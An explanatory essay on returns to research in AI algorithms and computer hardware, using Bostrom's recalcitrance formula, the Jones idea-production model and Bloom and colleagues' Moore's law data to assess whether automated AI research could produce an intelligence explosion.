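# Returns to Research in AI Algorithms and Hardware, and What They Imply for Takeoff

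## The question and the terms it needs

Returns to research measure how much a technology improves when more research goes into it. In crops, drugs and computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries came first. Artificial intelligence differs from these fields in that it can do some of the research on itself, so a better AI system can help more in building the next one. AI companies already use their systems this way to some degree. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

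When AI does AI research, each improvement adds to the research effort, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. If effort grows faster, progress accelerates with no further help from outside. If difficulty grows faster, progress fades, even with AI doing all of the work. Which one grows faster is an empirical question, though the argument over it began without any data.

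### Good's argument and the step it skips

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again. Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with this passage and notes that many people have since disputed the word "unquestionably".

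Machines that design better machines don't necessarily improve at an increasing rate. For example, a machine might design a successor 10% more capable than itself, which then designs one 5% more capable again, with each later gain half the last. Every machine in this line designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. If every gain were 10% and took a year, capability would grow by 10% a year indefinitely, without an explosion. For the growth rate to rise, the gains have to get larger or the intervals between them shorter.

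The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In the halving example that premise is false. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same criticism of Good in economic terms. An explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of some input that AI cannot supply. They therefore distinguish the automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration. People often conflate the two, but the first can happen without the second. AI research is automated when AI can do the researchers' work at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and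 every other outside input stay fixed.

Feedback is common but usually weak. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide for an online reading group, gives an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. The company then makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a gain too small to notice. The feedback becomes interesting only when the product does a large share of the work that goes into the product.

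### Effort divided by resistance

The reading group's subject was Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, which put the two sides of the race into one formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a team of 100 raises a system's score by ten points in one year, and it takes an equally skilled team of 200 to add ten more points the next year, recalcitrance has doubled. Bostrom noted that anyone who knew the effort and the resulting rate of improvement could calculate recalcitrance this way. Grace observes that the formula is true by definition. Any disagreement is therefore about its two terms.

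Bostrom used it to analyse takeoff, which he defines as the period between a machine matching a typical adult's intellect and vastly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. If a machine reached the first point in January 2030 and the second in January 2032, he would call the two-year takeoff moderate. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. The system may reach a crossover along the way, after which its own actions drive most of its improvement. From then on, any gain in capability also increases optimisation power. A takeoff can therefore be fast even while recalcitrance rises, if optimisation power rises quickly enough.

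What would recalcitrance be at that stage? Bostrom looked at three things one could improve: algorithms, content and hardware.

For algorithms, he found cases where recalcitrance might be very low. Programmers might miss one key insight for years while solving everything else, so that the first system to have it jumps past the human level. Or a system might have a specialised and a general way of solving problems. The general one improves steadily, but nobody sees any gain until it overtakes the specialised one, and from then on the whole system improves at the general one's pace. He also suspected that people misjudge progress below the human level, because a mouse and a chimpanzee both look stupid to us. The usual reason for expecting recalcitrance to grow is that designers make the easiest improvements first. A commenter under Grace's guide pointed out that two of the three cases for low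 recalcitrance describe how an observer could mistake low recalcitrance for high. The other case, the late key insight, could apply to any technology and seems rarely to happen on a large scale. That objection seems right, and it leaves the case for easy algorithmic progress weak.

Content means what the system knows. In 2014, Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed. It masters the Library of Congress within weeks and ends up far more capable with no change to its algorithms. A commenter in the same discussion asked why a machine able to read that fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. As the commenter expected, developers trained today's models on internet text from the start. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current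 rate of progress past 2028.

Hardware seemed the easiest of the three to increase. Twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, so a program that first ran on a PC could get a thousand times the computing power for a million dollars. Bostrom added that the first human-level machine might instead come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, in which case nobody could scale it up cheaply. This caveat has held up better than the main point, because a thousandfold increase is no longer cheap. Frontier AI companies now spend more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

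Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, while calling the formula "merely qualitative" and the shape of the recalcitrance curve "not yet well characterized". In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objected that the formula had no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. He showed that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, there is no intelligence explosion and the system improves by a roughly constant amount each year. (He also wrote, incorrectly, that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance; the book discusses it directly after introducing the formula.) Benthall also argued that a self-improving predictor must run into limits, since no machine can be more than perfectly accurate or calculate faster than its hardware allows. Such limits surely exist, but his argument gives no indication of how far off they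 are, and a takeoff could be over long before a system reached them.

### Progress per unit of effort

One of Bostrom's illustrations shows how much a takeoff forecast depends on the missing numbers. He supposed that a roughly constant amount of outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, about the historical pace of computing. Recalcitrance must then fall as the system improves, since the same effort produces ever larger absolute gains. If it keeps falling this way past the crossover, with the system adding its own effort, capability grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. This result depends on outside effort being roughly constant. If effort was growing from one doubling to the next, recalcitrance fell by less than he supposed, and if effort grew fast enough, recalcitrance did not fall at all.

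Yudkowsky had described the difficulty a year earlier, in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The report recounts a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. Yudkowsky asked why Kurzweil's chart continued the same trend past the point where a cheap computer has a billion times the power of a human brain, since minds that powerful would surely design chips faster than people do. In his view, Moore's law reflected only how fast human engineers had advanced along some underlying curve of difficulty.

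Yudkowsky then ran the naive extrapolation in the other direction. It assumes that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and that these researchers then run on the computers, so they think faster as the chips get faster. The next doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe this figure. It assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, and nobody knew whether it does. He noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, though computing power had grown even faster.

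Yudkowsky called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gets by using its thinking ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below one, and grows if k is above one. At k = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky sketched an "intelligence fizzle", an "intelligence combustion" and an "intelligence explosion" for returns below one, slightly above one and far above one, respectively. He warned that he meant the reactor as a simple case to start from and not as evidence about AI. Fermi could calculate k beforehand because he understood uranium, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how to improve a mind.

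The historical evidence is also mixed. In chess, multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor adds only a fixed number of rating points, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But better algorithms gave a later program, Deep Rybka 3, a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, on about a fifth of the computing speed. Human evolution did not slow down as brains improved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky concluded that these cases describe returns to different kinds of investment and so do not conflict, and that choosing one as the model for AI does not settle the question.

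So Yudkowsky called for measurement, or at least for claims precise enough that measurement could refute them. He wanted each side to write down its growth curves, as functions from cumulative investment to output, and say which historical observations would rule them out. Researchers could then build a common model that includes all the curves and weigh them against the historical record. He expected this exercise to confirm an explosion, and he thought the record already ruled out most regular curves that didn't produce one. He did not carry it out, and neither he nor Bostrom estimated the quantity that both considered decisive.

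### The terms, with a made-up company

Measuring the returns to research requires more exact terms than "effort" and "intelligence". The examples use an invented company with 100 human researchers, AI agents that together do as much research as another 100 people would, and 10,000 chips. The company uses 4,000 chips to test new ideas and the other 6,000 to train its next model, run its agents and serve customers.

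The company's 4,000 chips are its experimental compute, the computing power it uses to test research ideas. Research effort, written R, is a single quantity that combines all the inputs to research: human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. R doubles if the company doubles all three. If it doubles only the AI researchers, R rises by a smaller amount, which depends on how well they can make up for a shortage of people and chips.

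An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more human researchers made the company's discoveries come 0.5% faster, the elasticity would be 0.5. If it stayed at that value, doubling the researchers would speed up discovery by about 41%. Cunningham and colleagues describe every link in the loop with an elasticity, because percentages let them compare quantities that have no common unit, such as staff and test scores. This partly answers Benthall's complaint about units.

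Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needed 1,000 chips for a month last year to train a model to a certain test score, and needs 500 chips for a month this year, A has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the company trains its next model with three times the computing power and twice the algorithmic efficiency, it has six times the effective compute. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and six times the computing power.

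### Three routes for the feedback

Chan and colleagues distinguish three areas where AI can contribute to its own progress: software and, within hardware, the quality and quantity of chips.

The first route is better algorithms. If AI researchers find a training method that needs half the computing power, their company can use it to build a better model on the chips it already owns. The second is chip design, where AI helps engineers design chips that do more calculations per dollar or per watt. The third is chip production, where AI helps build and run factories or earns money to buy more chips.

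These routes differ greatly in speed. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while better or more numerous chips usually have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Fermi's reactor shows how much such a delay matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out late, and because the reaction needed them to keep growing, it doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, Yudkowsky notes, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

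Most of the current argument is therefore about whether the first route could be enough without the other two. A software intelligence explosion would be self-sustaining acceleration through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. It would not have to wait for factories, but researchers would have to test new algorithms on the same number of chips.

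## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show how a loop that runs on better algorithms alone can fade or speed up. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the algorithms are twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fades.

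Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total stays under eight months however many follow. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if the next doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and fades if it needs more.

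### The Jones model

Most research on the question uses a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, apply it to single technologies. With R for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

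The term R^λ gives the immediate effect of more effort. If λ (lambda) is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort speeds progress up by only about 52%, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The term A^(−β) describes how past progress affects growth. If β (beta) is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given effort produces by 29%. With λ at 0.6, a company would need 78% more effort after each doubling to keep A growing at the same rate. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and constant effort produces a constant growth rate.

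When β is above zero and effort is constant, growth slows down. Economies nevertheless grew steadily for a long time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes Jones's explanation that better technology allowed the population to grow, and that the growing population kept technology advancing. The AI feedback loop has the same structure, with AI systems in place of people.

The formula also gives a precise definition of Bostrom's recalcitrance. He divided effort by recalcitrance to get the absolute rate of improvement, which is the growth rate times A. If R^λ counts as the effort, recalcitrance is A^(β−1) divided by θ, which rises with A if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1. At β = 0.5, recalcitrance in this sense falls as the technology improves, yet constant effort yields smaller and smaller percentage gains. Bostrom's example of constant effort that doubles capability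 every 18 months corresponds to β = 0, and Benthall's case, where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, corresponds to β = 2. The two cases differ only in the value of β, which one can try to measure.

The number depends on the scale, though. Ord points out that chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially on that measure. Erdil and colleagues suggest applying the formula to a scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential growth in the technology. Algorithmic efficiency is a natural candidate, because improvements to it multiply.

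### Reading r from two growth rates

Under balanced growth, A and R each grow at a steady rate, written g_A and g_R. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if rising effort pushes it up exactly as fast as rising difficulty pulls it down. The push is λ × g_R and the pull is β × g_A. Setting them equal gives the returns to research, r:

r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_R

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. This calculation doesn't require knowing λ or β.

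Research effort combines several inputs, so its growth rate is a weighted average of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the most cost-effective mix of inputs, each input's weight is its share of the research budget. Suppose salaries are a third of the budget and the number of researchers grows at 30% a year, while computing power is the other two thirds and grows at 60%. Research effort then grows at 50% a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows at 75% a year, r is 75/50, or 1.5.

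This shortcut is exact only when growth is steady. If a company suddenly starts expanding its research much faster, algorithmic progress takes time to catch up, and in the meantime the ratio understates r. Erdil and colleagues recommend the shortcut only for rough estimates and warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

The shortcut also yields only r, the ratio of λ to β. For example, r is the same when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 as when λ is 0.96 and β is 0.8. According to Erdil and colleagues, estimating λ and β separately requires at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. The separate estimates matter because r determines whether a loop accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β.

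### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of hardware is fixed. How much does effort rise when algorithms improve? Chan and colleagues consider two cases. If the improvement makes AI systems cheaper to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. If it makes them cheaper to train, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is also worth twice as many researchers, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases R is proportional to A, and the formula becomes:

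growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Ord observes that a model of running costs describes a "labour explosion", since the researchers multiply without getting any smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

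The table shows three cases, all with λ = 0.6 and a starting pace of threefold improvement per year. To diverge means to pass every finite level.

| β | r | Change in growth rate each time A doubles | Time until A diverges | Time if automation first multiplies the pace by eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | −34% | never | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | about 9 years | about 14 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | +23% | about 3 years | about 4½ months |

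The percentages come from raising 2 to the power λ−β. For r = 1.2, that is 2^0.1, or about 1.07. The times come from adding up how long each small gain in A takes as A goes to infinity, a method Ord sets out. In this model the sum is 1 ÷ ((λ−β) × starting growth rate). A threefold annual improvement is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1 per year, so r = 1.2 gives 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1.1), or roughly nine years.

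Growth can therefore accelerate slowly even when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, A rises about a thousandfold in the first four and a half years, but its growth rate only doubles. If the growth rate had stayed constant, A would have risen about 150-fold. The same r can also produce different speeds. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but A would diverge after five and a half years instead of nine.

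The last column shows the effect of a jump in research effort at the start. A company that automates its research may add a very large number of AI researchers at once. If λ is 0.6, multiplying research effort by 32 makes progress eight times as fast and shortens all later times by a factor of eight.

Such a jump can matter more than r for years. With r = 0.5 and an eightfold jump, A improves about 21-fold in the first year, although the pace falls throughout. With r = 1.2 and no jump, A improves 3.2-fold in the same period. The fading loop stays ahead for about three and a half years. Forethought gives a similar example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

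### The condition for a real company

Research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency only if AI supplies all of it. In a company that also depends on people and on chips for experiments, it rises by less. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

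A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by some percentage, the better AI raises research effort by some percentage, and the extra effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency again. The first two responses are measured as elasticities, and the third is the return to research, r. Progress accelerates if the product of all three is greater than 1, because the original 1% gain then leads to a further gain of more than 1%. This product has the same role as k in Fermi's reactor. If research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the first two elasticities multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

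Capability has no natural unit, so the size of each of the two responses depends on the scale chosen for capability. Changing the scale would raise one and lower the other by the same factor, leaving their product unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the full product is still below 1 but has been rising.

In the invented company, AI agents do half of the researchers' work. Suppose that only labour matters, that AI labour can replace human labour one for one, and that 1% better algorithms give the company 1% more AI labour. Total labour then rises by only 0.5%. At r = 1.2, the product is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the loop fades. For the product to pass 1, AI would have to do more than five sixths of the work at r = 1.2, or more than half at r = 2.

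The need for compute to run experiments makes the condition harder to meet. If 1% more labour on the same chips raised research effort by only 0.5%, then at r = 1.2 the product would be 0.6 even with AI doing all the work. Estimates of r from periods when staff and computing power grew together can hide this effect. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if one counts only the returns to extra labour, which is what matters when the stock of chips is fixed.

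### Temporary spurts

The condition can hold one year and fail the next because elasticities change. For example, if AI goes from doing half of the invented company's work to doing 90% of it, a 1% increase in AI labour raises the total by 0.9% instead of 0.5%. Elasticities can also fall, in which case progress speeds up for a while and then slows. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it very likely, because AI will help more with some parts of research than with others.

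Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1% improvement in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the step has become nine times as efficient, it takes only a tenth of the computing power still needed, and a 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.1%. Even if the step needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. AI would have to start improving the other step for progress to continue.

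Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using more of that capacity can at most double its efficiency. Forethought expects r to fall as algorithms approach the best that a fixed amount of hardware allows, and to reach zero at that limit, but nobody knows where the limit is.

Tasks that AI cannot do at all can have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that must all be done, where doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and is below 1 in this model. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most 100 times what the humans could produce alone. If AI can do 95%, the limit is 400 times.

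More efficient AI researchers bring the company closer to this limit, but only more capable ones raise it. Greater capability is not enough on its own, because the company then has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore derives two thresholds, one for how fast AI gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and one for how fast the share of tasks it cannot do shrinks. Acceleration lasts only if progress passes both, however far it exceeds one of them. In his model the share AI cannot do never reaches zero, so lasting acceleration doesn't require full automation.

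His definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes temporary spurts by requiring the growth rate to keep rising by at least some fixed percentage for each 1% rise in A, however large A becomes. No measurement can establish that this will hold in the future. A measured product above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but how long the acceleration continues depends on how the elasticities change.

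### Acceleration without infinity

If the exponents are constant, AI does all the research, and r is not 1, progress in the Jones model either slows down forever or becomes infinite at a definite date. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration can be self-sustaining without that happening.

Ord shows that growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but capability is finite on every date. For capability to become infinite by a certain date, the feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds the next would have to run infinitely many times before then. The time each round takes would have to fall towards zero.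 Ord thinks this highly unlikely, because parts of the work, such as training a new model, take a minimum time. He suggests that growth would instead speed up for a period, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling.

The nine years in the table are thus the time by which something the formula leaves out must have slowed progress, not a forecast that anything will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally.

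### Growth of a few per cent a year

The main objection to using the Jones model for AI is that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve rates in the double digits or higher. Chan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that the models break down at the extreme, where they imply that infinite labour produces infinite progress. In reality, researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and hardware can only run so fast.

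One reply is that a model can be useful over a limited range. Exponential growth describes the early part of many processes that later level off, and Ord argues that the same could hold for faster-than-exponential growth. If AI levels off only after improving by many orders of magnitude, a formula that fits until shortly before then would describe most of the change. Researchers have also applied the formula to technologies that improve far faster than whole economies. Forethought, for example, uses an estimate of r for image recognition, where it reports that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

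These replies are only partly convincing. Image recognition shows that the technology can improve quickly, but its research effort came from a growing community of people, so it gives little information about what happens when effort rises 32-fold at once, as in the table's last column. If some work has to happen in sequence, λ will fall as more researchers join. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.6 over that range, 32 times the effort would make progress less than three times as fast, rather than eight times as fast. If λ then stayed at 0.3 with β at 0.5, r would be 0.6, and the loop would fade.

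## Returns to research in computer hardware

Computer chips provide one of the longest records of how much progress research effort produces. The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is the original form of Moore's law. The industry is small enough for economists to add up most of its research spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) did so in one of its case studies and found that progress in chips had become much harder to achieve. Yet its numbers imply that r was about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

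### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. To test this, Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the models were right, this ratio would stay constant.

For Moore's law, they used a steady growth rate of 35% a year. This is a continuous rate, equivalent to doubling every two years or growing 41% from one year to the next.

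They measured research effort by the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide, including Intel, Texas Instruments, Samsung and several early firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A firm that spends $100 million when that income is $50,000 counts as 2,000 researchers, even if half the money goes to laboratory equipment. Dividing by income corrects for the rising cost of hiring a researcher. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

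By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year, while chips kept improving at a constant rate. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Yudkowsky had noted that computing power grew faster than Intel's research effort, and these figures show how much faster it grew than the whole industry's.

### An r of about 5

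Output grew 35% a year and research effort grew 6.8%, so r, the ratio of the two, is 5.1. Over the whole period, the transistor count doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times.

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and report the same result as a β of 0.2. They also tried a λ of 0.75, which would lower β to 0.15. The choice of λ does not affect r, which depends only on the two growth rates.

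Ideas can get harder to find while r stays high because r depends on how much research productivity falls with each doubling of the transistor count. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the transistor count rose about three million-fold, so each doubling reduced the growth that a given research effort could produce by only 13%. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort, as in a feedback loop where the researchers are AIs running on the chips, growth would have sped up by 74% each time. For r to be as low as 1, research effort would also have had to rise three million-fold.

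The paper's other cases look very different. The last column below is 1 divided by β, which equals r when λ is 1.

| Case | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures of research) | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

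Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips have by far the lowest β. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to demand for better chips, which are useful in so many products that the industry kept expanding its research. It therefore advanced much further than other industries did, and further improvements became harder to find as it advanced.

The figure for the whole economy is the least secure in the table because it measures progress by total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. A measure that falls during such a decade is a poor guide to invention. Asterisk's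 *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* instead attributes weak productivity growth to markets that have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. Despite these objections, Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement that constant research effort doesn't produce constant growth.

A low β makes little difference to Yudkowsky's naive extrapolation, in which the chip researchers run on their own chips and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. The extrapolation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought, whereas at a β of 0.2 each takes 15% more than the last. The second doubling then takes 10.3 months instead of 9, the third takes 5.9 instead of 4.5, and the total rises from 36 months to 42. The rate at which chip ideas have been getting harder to find would therefore not prevent this explosion.

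### Which firms and which researchers

Estimates of research effort depend on which firms' spending is counted, and how much of it. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. The share of Intel's patents that were for semiconductors, for example, fell from about 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Their narrowest count of relevant research gives an 8-fold rise in effort and an r of about 7.3, while a broader one gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. Counting only Intel would give a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, and much of its later growth replaced research at other firms.

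The blog Nintil questioned the list of firms because Intel's spending far exceeds the others' in the later years, and because the list includes firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices that may never have made a record-setting processor. Nintil repeated the calculation for the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the industry's equipment suppliers, both of which work on fitting more transistors into less space. Adjusted for wages, their research spending rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. This matches the paper's narrow estimate of an 8-fold rise, so Nintil concluded that the original result stands.

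The match is misleading, though, because the paper's 8-fold rise took 43 years and Nintil's took 20. Nintil's figures imply that effort grew at about 10.5% a year, faster than in the paper's main estimate. If the transistor count kept doubling every two years, r was about 3.3 for these firms.

Guzey and colleagues argued that the 18-fold rise could be an illusion. They started from the narrow 8-fold figure and added three assumptions:

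- Half of today's semiconductor research serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which reduces the rise to 4-fold.
- The typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, because the best people now go into software. On their reading of studies of gifted students, such a researcher has a quarter as many ideas, which cancels the rest of the rise.
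- The firms have become old and bureaucratic, which makes it twice as hard to get an idea into production. Ideas themselves would then have become easier to find.

They called this a hypothetical exercise and said it was implausible that the number of researchers needed had stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors replied by asking whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005.

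These corrections would raise r for an AI feedback loop. If effort rose only 4-fold, it grew at 3.2% a year and r was about 11. If effort did not rise at all, ideas never got harder to find, and r has no upper limit. The criticism therefore strengthens the case that returns in hardware were high, even though it weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

Guzey and colleagues also objected to how Bloom and his co-authors define an idea, as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in the same data rises about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold. The same difference between absolute and proportional progress affects Bostrom's formula. In his absolute sense, the recalcitrance of chips fell enormously. The objection doesn't change r, because r compares two growth rates and doesn't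 depend on how much one idea contributes.

### Transistors, speed and price

AI companies buy chips for their calculations per dollar and per watt, which can improve at a different rate from transistor count. Nintil calls transistor count the most optimistic version of Moore's law, since other measures of chip progress had already slowed by 2020.

Nvidia's chips for AI data centres show the difference. The A100, released in 2020, has 54 billion transistors. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses up to 400 watts. The B200, which began shipping in large numbers around the start of 2025, has 208 billion transistors and performs about 2,250 trillion such operations a second on 1,000 watts. The transistor count nearly quadrupled, but the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the A100's single piece. Transistors per piece not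 quite doubled, rising about 14% a year, while operations per watt rose 2.9-fold, or about 22% a year.

If research effort had continued to grow at 6.8% a year, these rates would put r at about 2 for density and 3 for energy efficiency. Effort has probably grown faster than that during the AI boom, in which case both figures are too high. Bloom and colleagues correctly note that any slowing of Moore's law would reinforce their finding that progress is getting harder, but it would also lower r.

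Calculations per dollar are harder to interpret because the price of a chip includes the seller's profit. When demand exceeds supply, the seller can raise the price, and buyers may see little improvement even though the technology has advanced. Over longer periods, the conclusion would change only if calculations per dollar took about ten years to double, which would lower r to 1 with effort growing at 6.8% a year.

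### How much of the progress research caused

Dividing one growth rate by another gives the returns to research only if research caused the growth, and part of the improvement in chips may have had other causes.

Some of the growth in transistor counts came from research in other fields. A discovery in materials science, for instance, can lead to a better chip without appearing in any chip company's research budget. Bloom and colleagues considered such spillovers and judged that they didn't undermine the paper's finding that chip researchers were becoming less productive, since outside help would make those researchers look more productive. That is correct, but spillovers can still inflate the estimate of r. If half of the growth in transistor counts came from outside, the industry's own research would account for growth of 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and r would fall from 5.1 to 2.6.

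Manufacturing experience may also explain part of the improvement. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936, holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose the total number of transistors ever made doubles every year and the cost of a transistor halves every two years. Under Wright's law, this is a 29% fall in cost per doubling of production. Under Moore's law, it is a halving every two years, and under the Jones model, it is a return on growing research effort. When production and research both grow at steady exponential rates, the cost data alone cannot show whether time, production or research is responsible.

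The explanations have different consequences for AI. If research is the cause, a million AI chip designers could make chips better even if factories didn't increase production. If experience is the cause, the designers would achieve little until factories had made many more chips. The two causes are hard to distinguish in practice because firms that sell more chips can afford more research.

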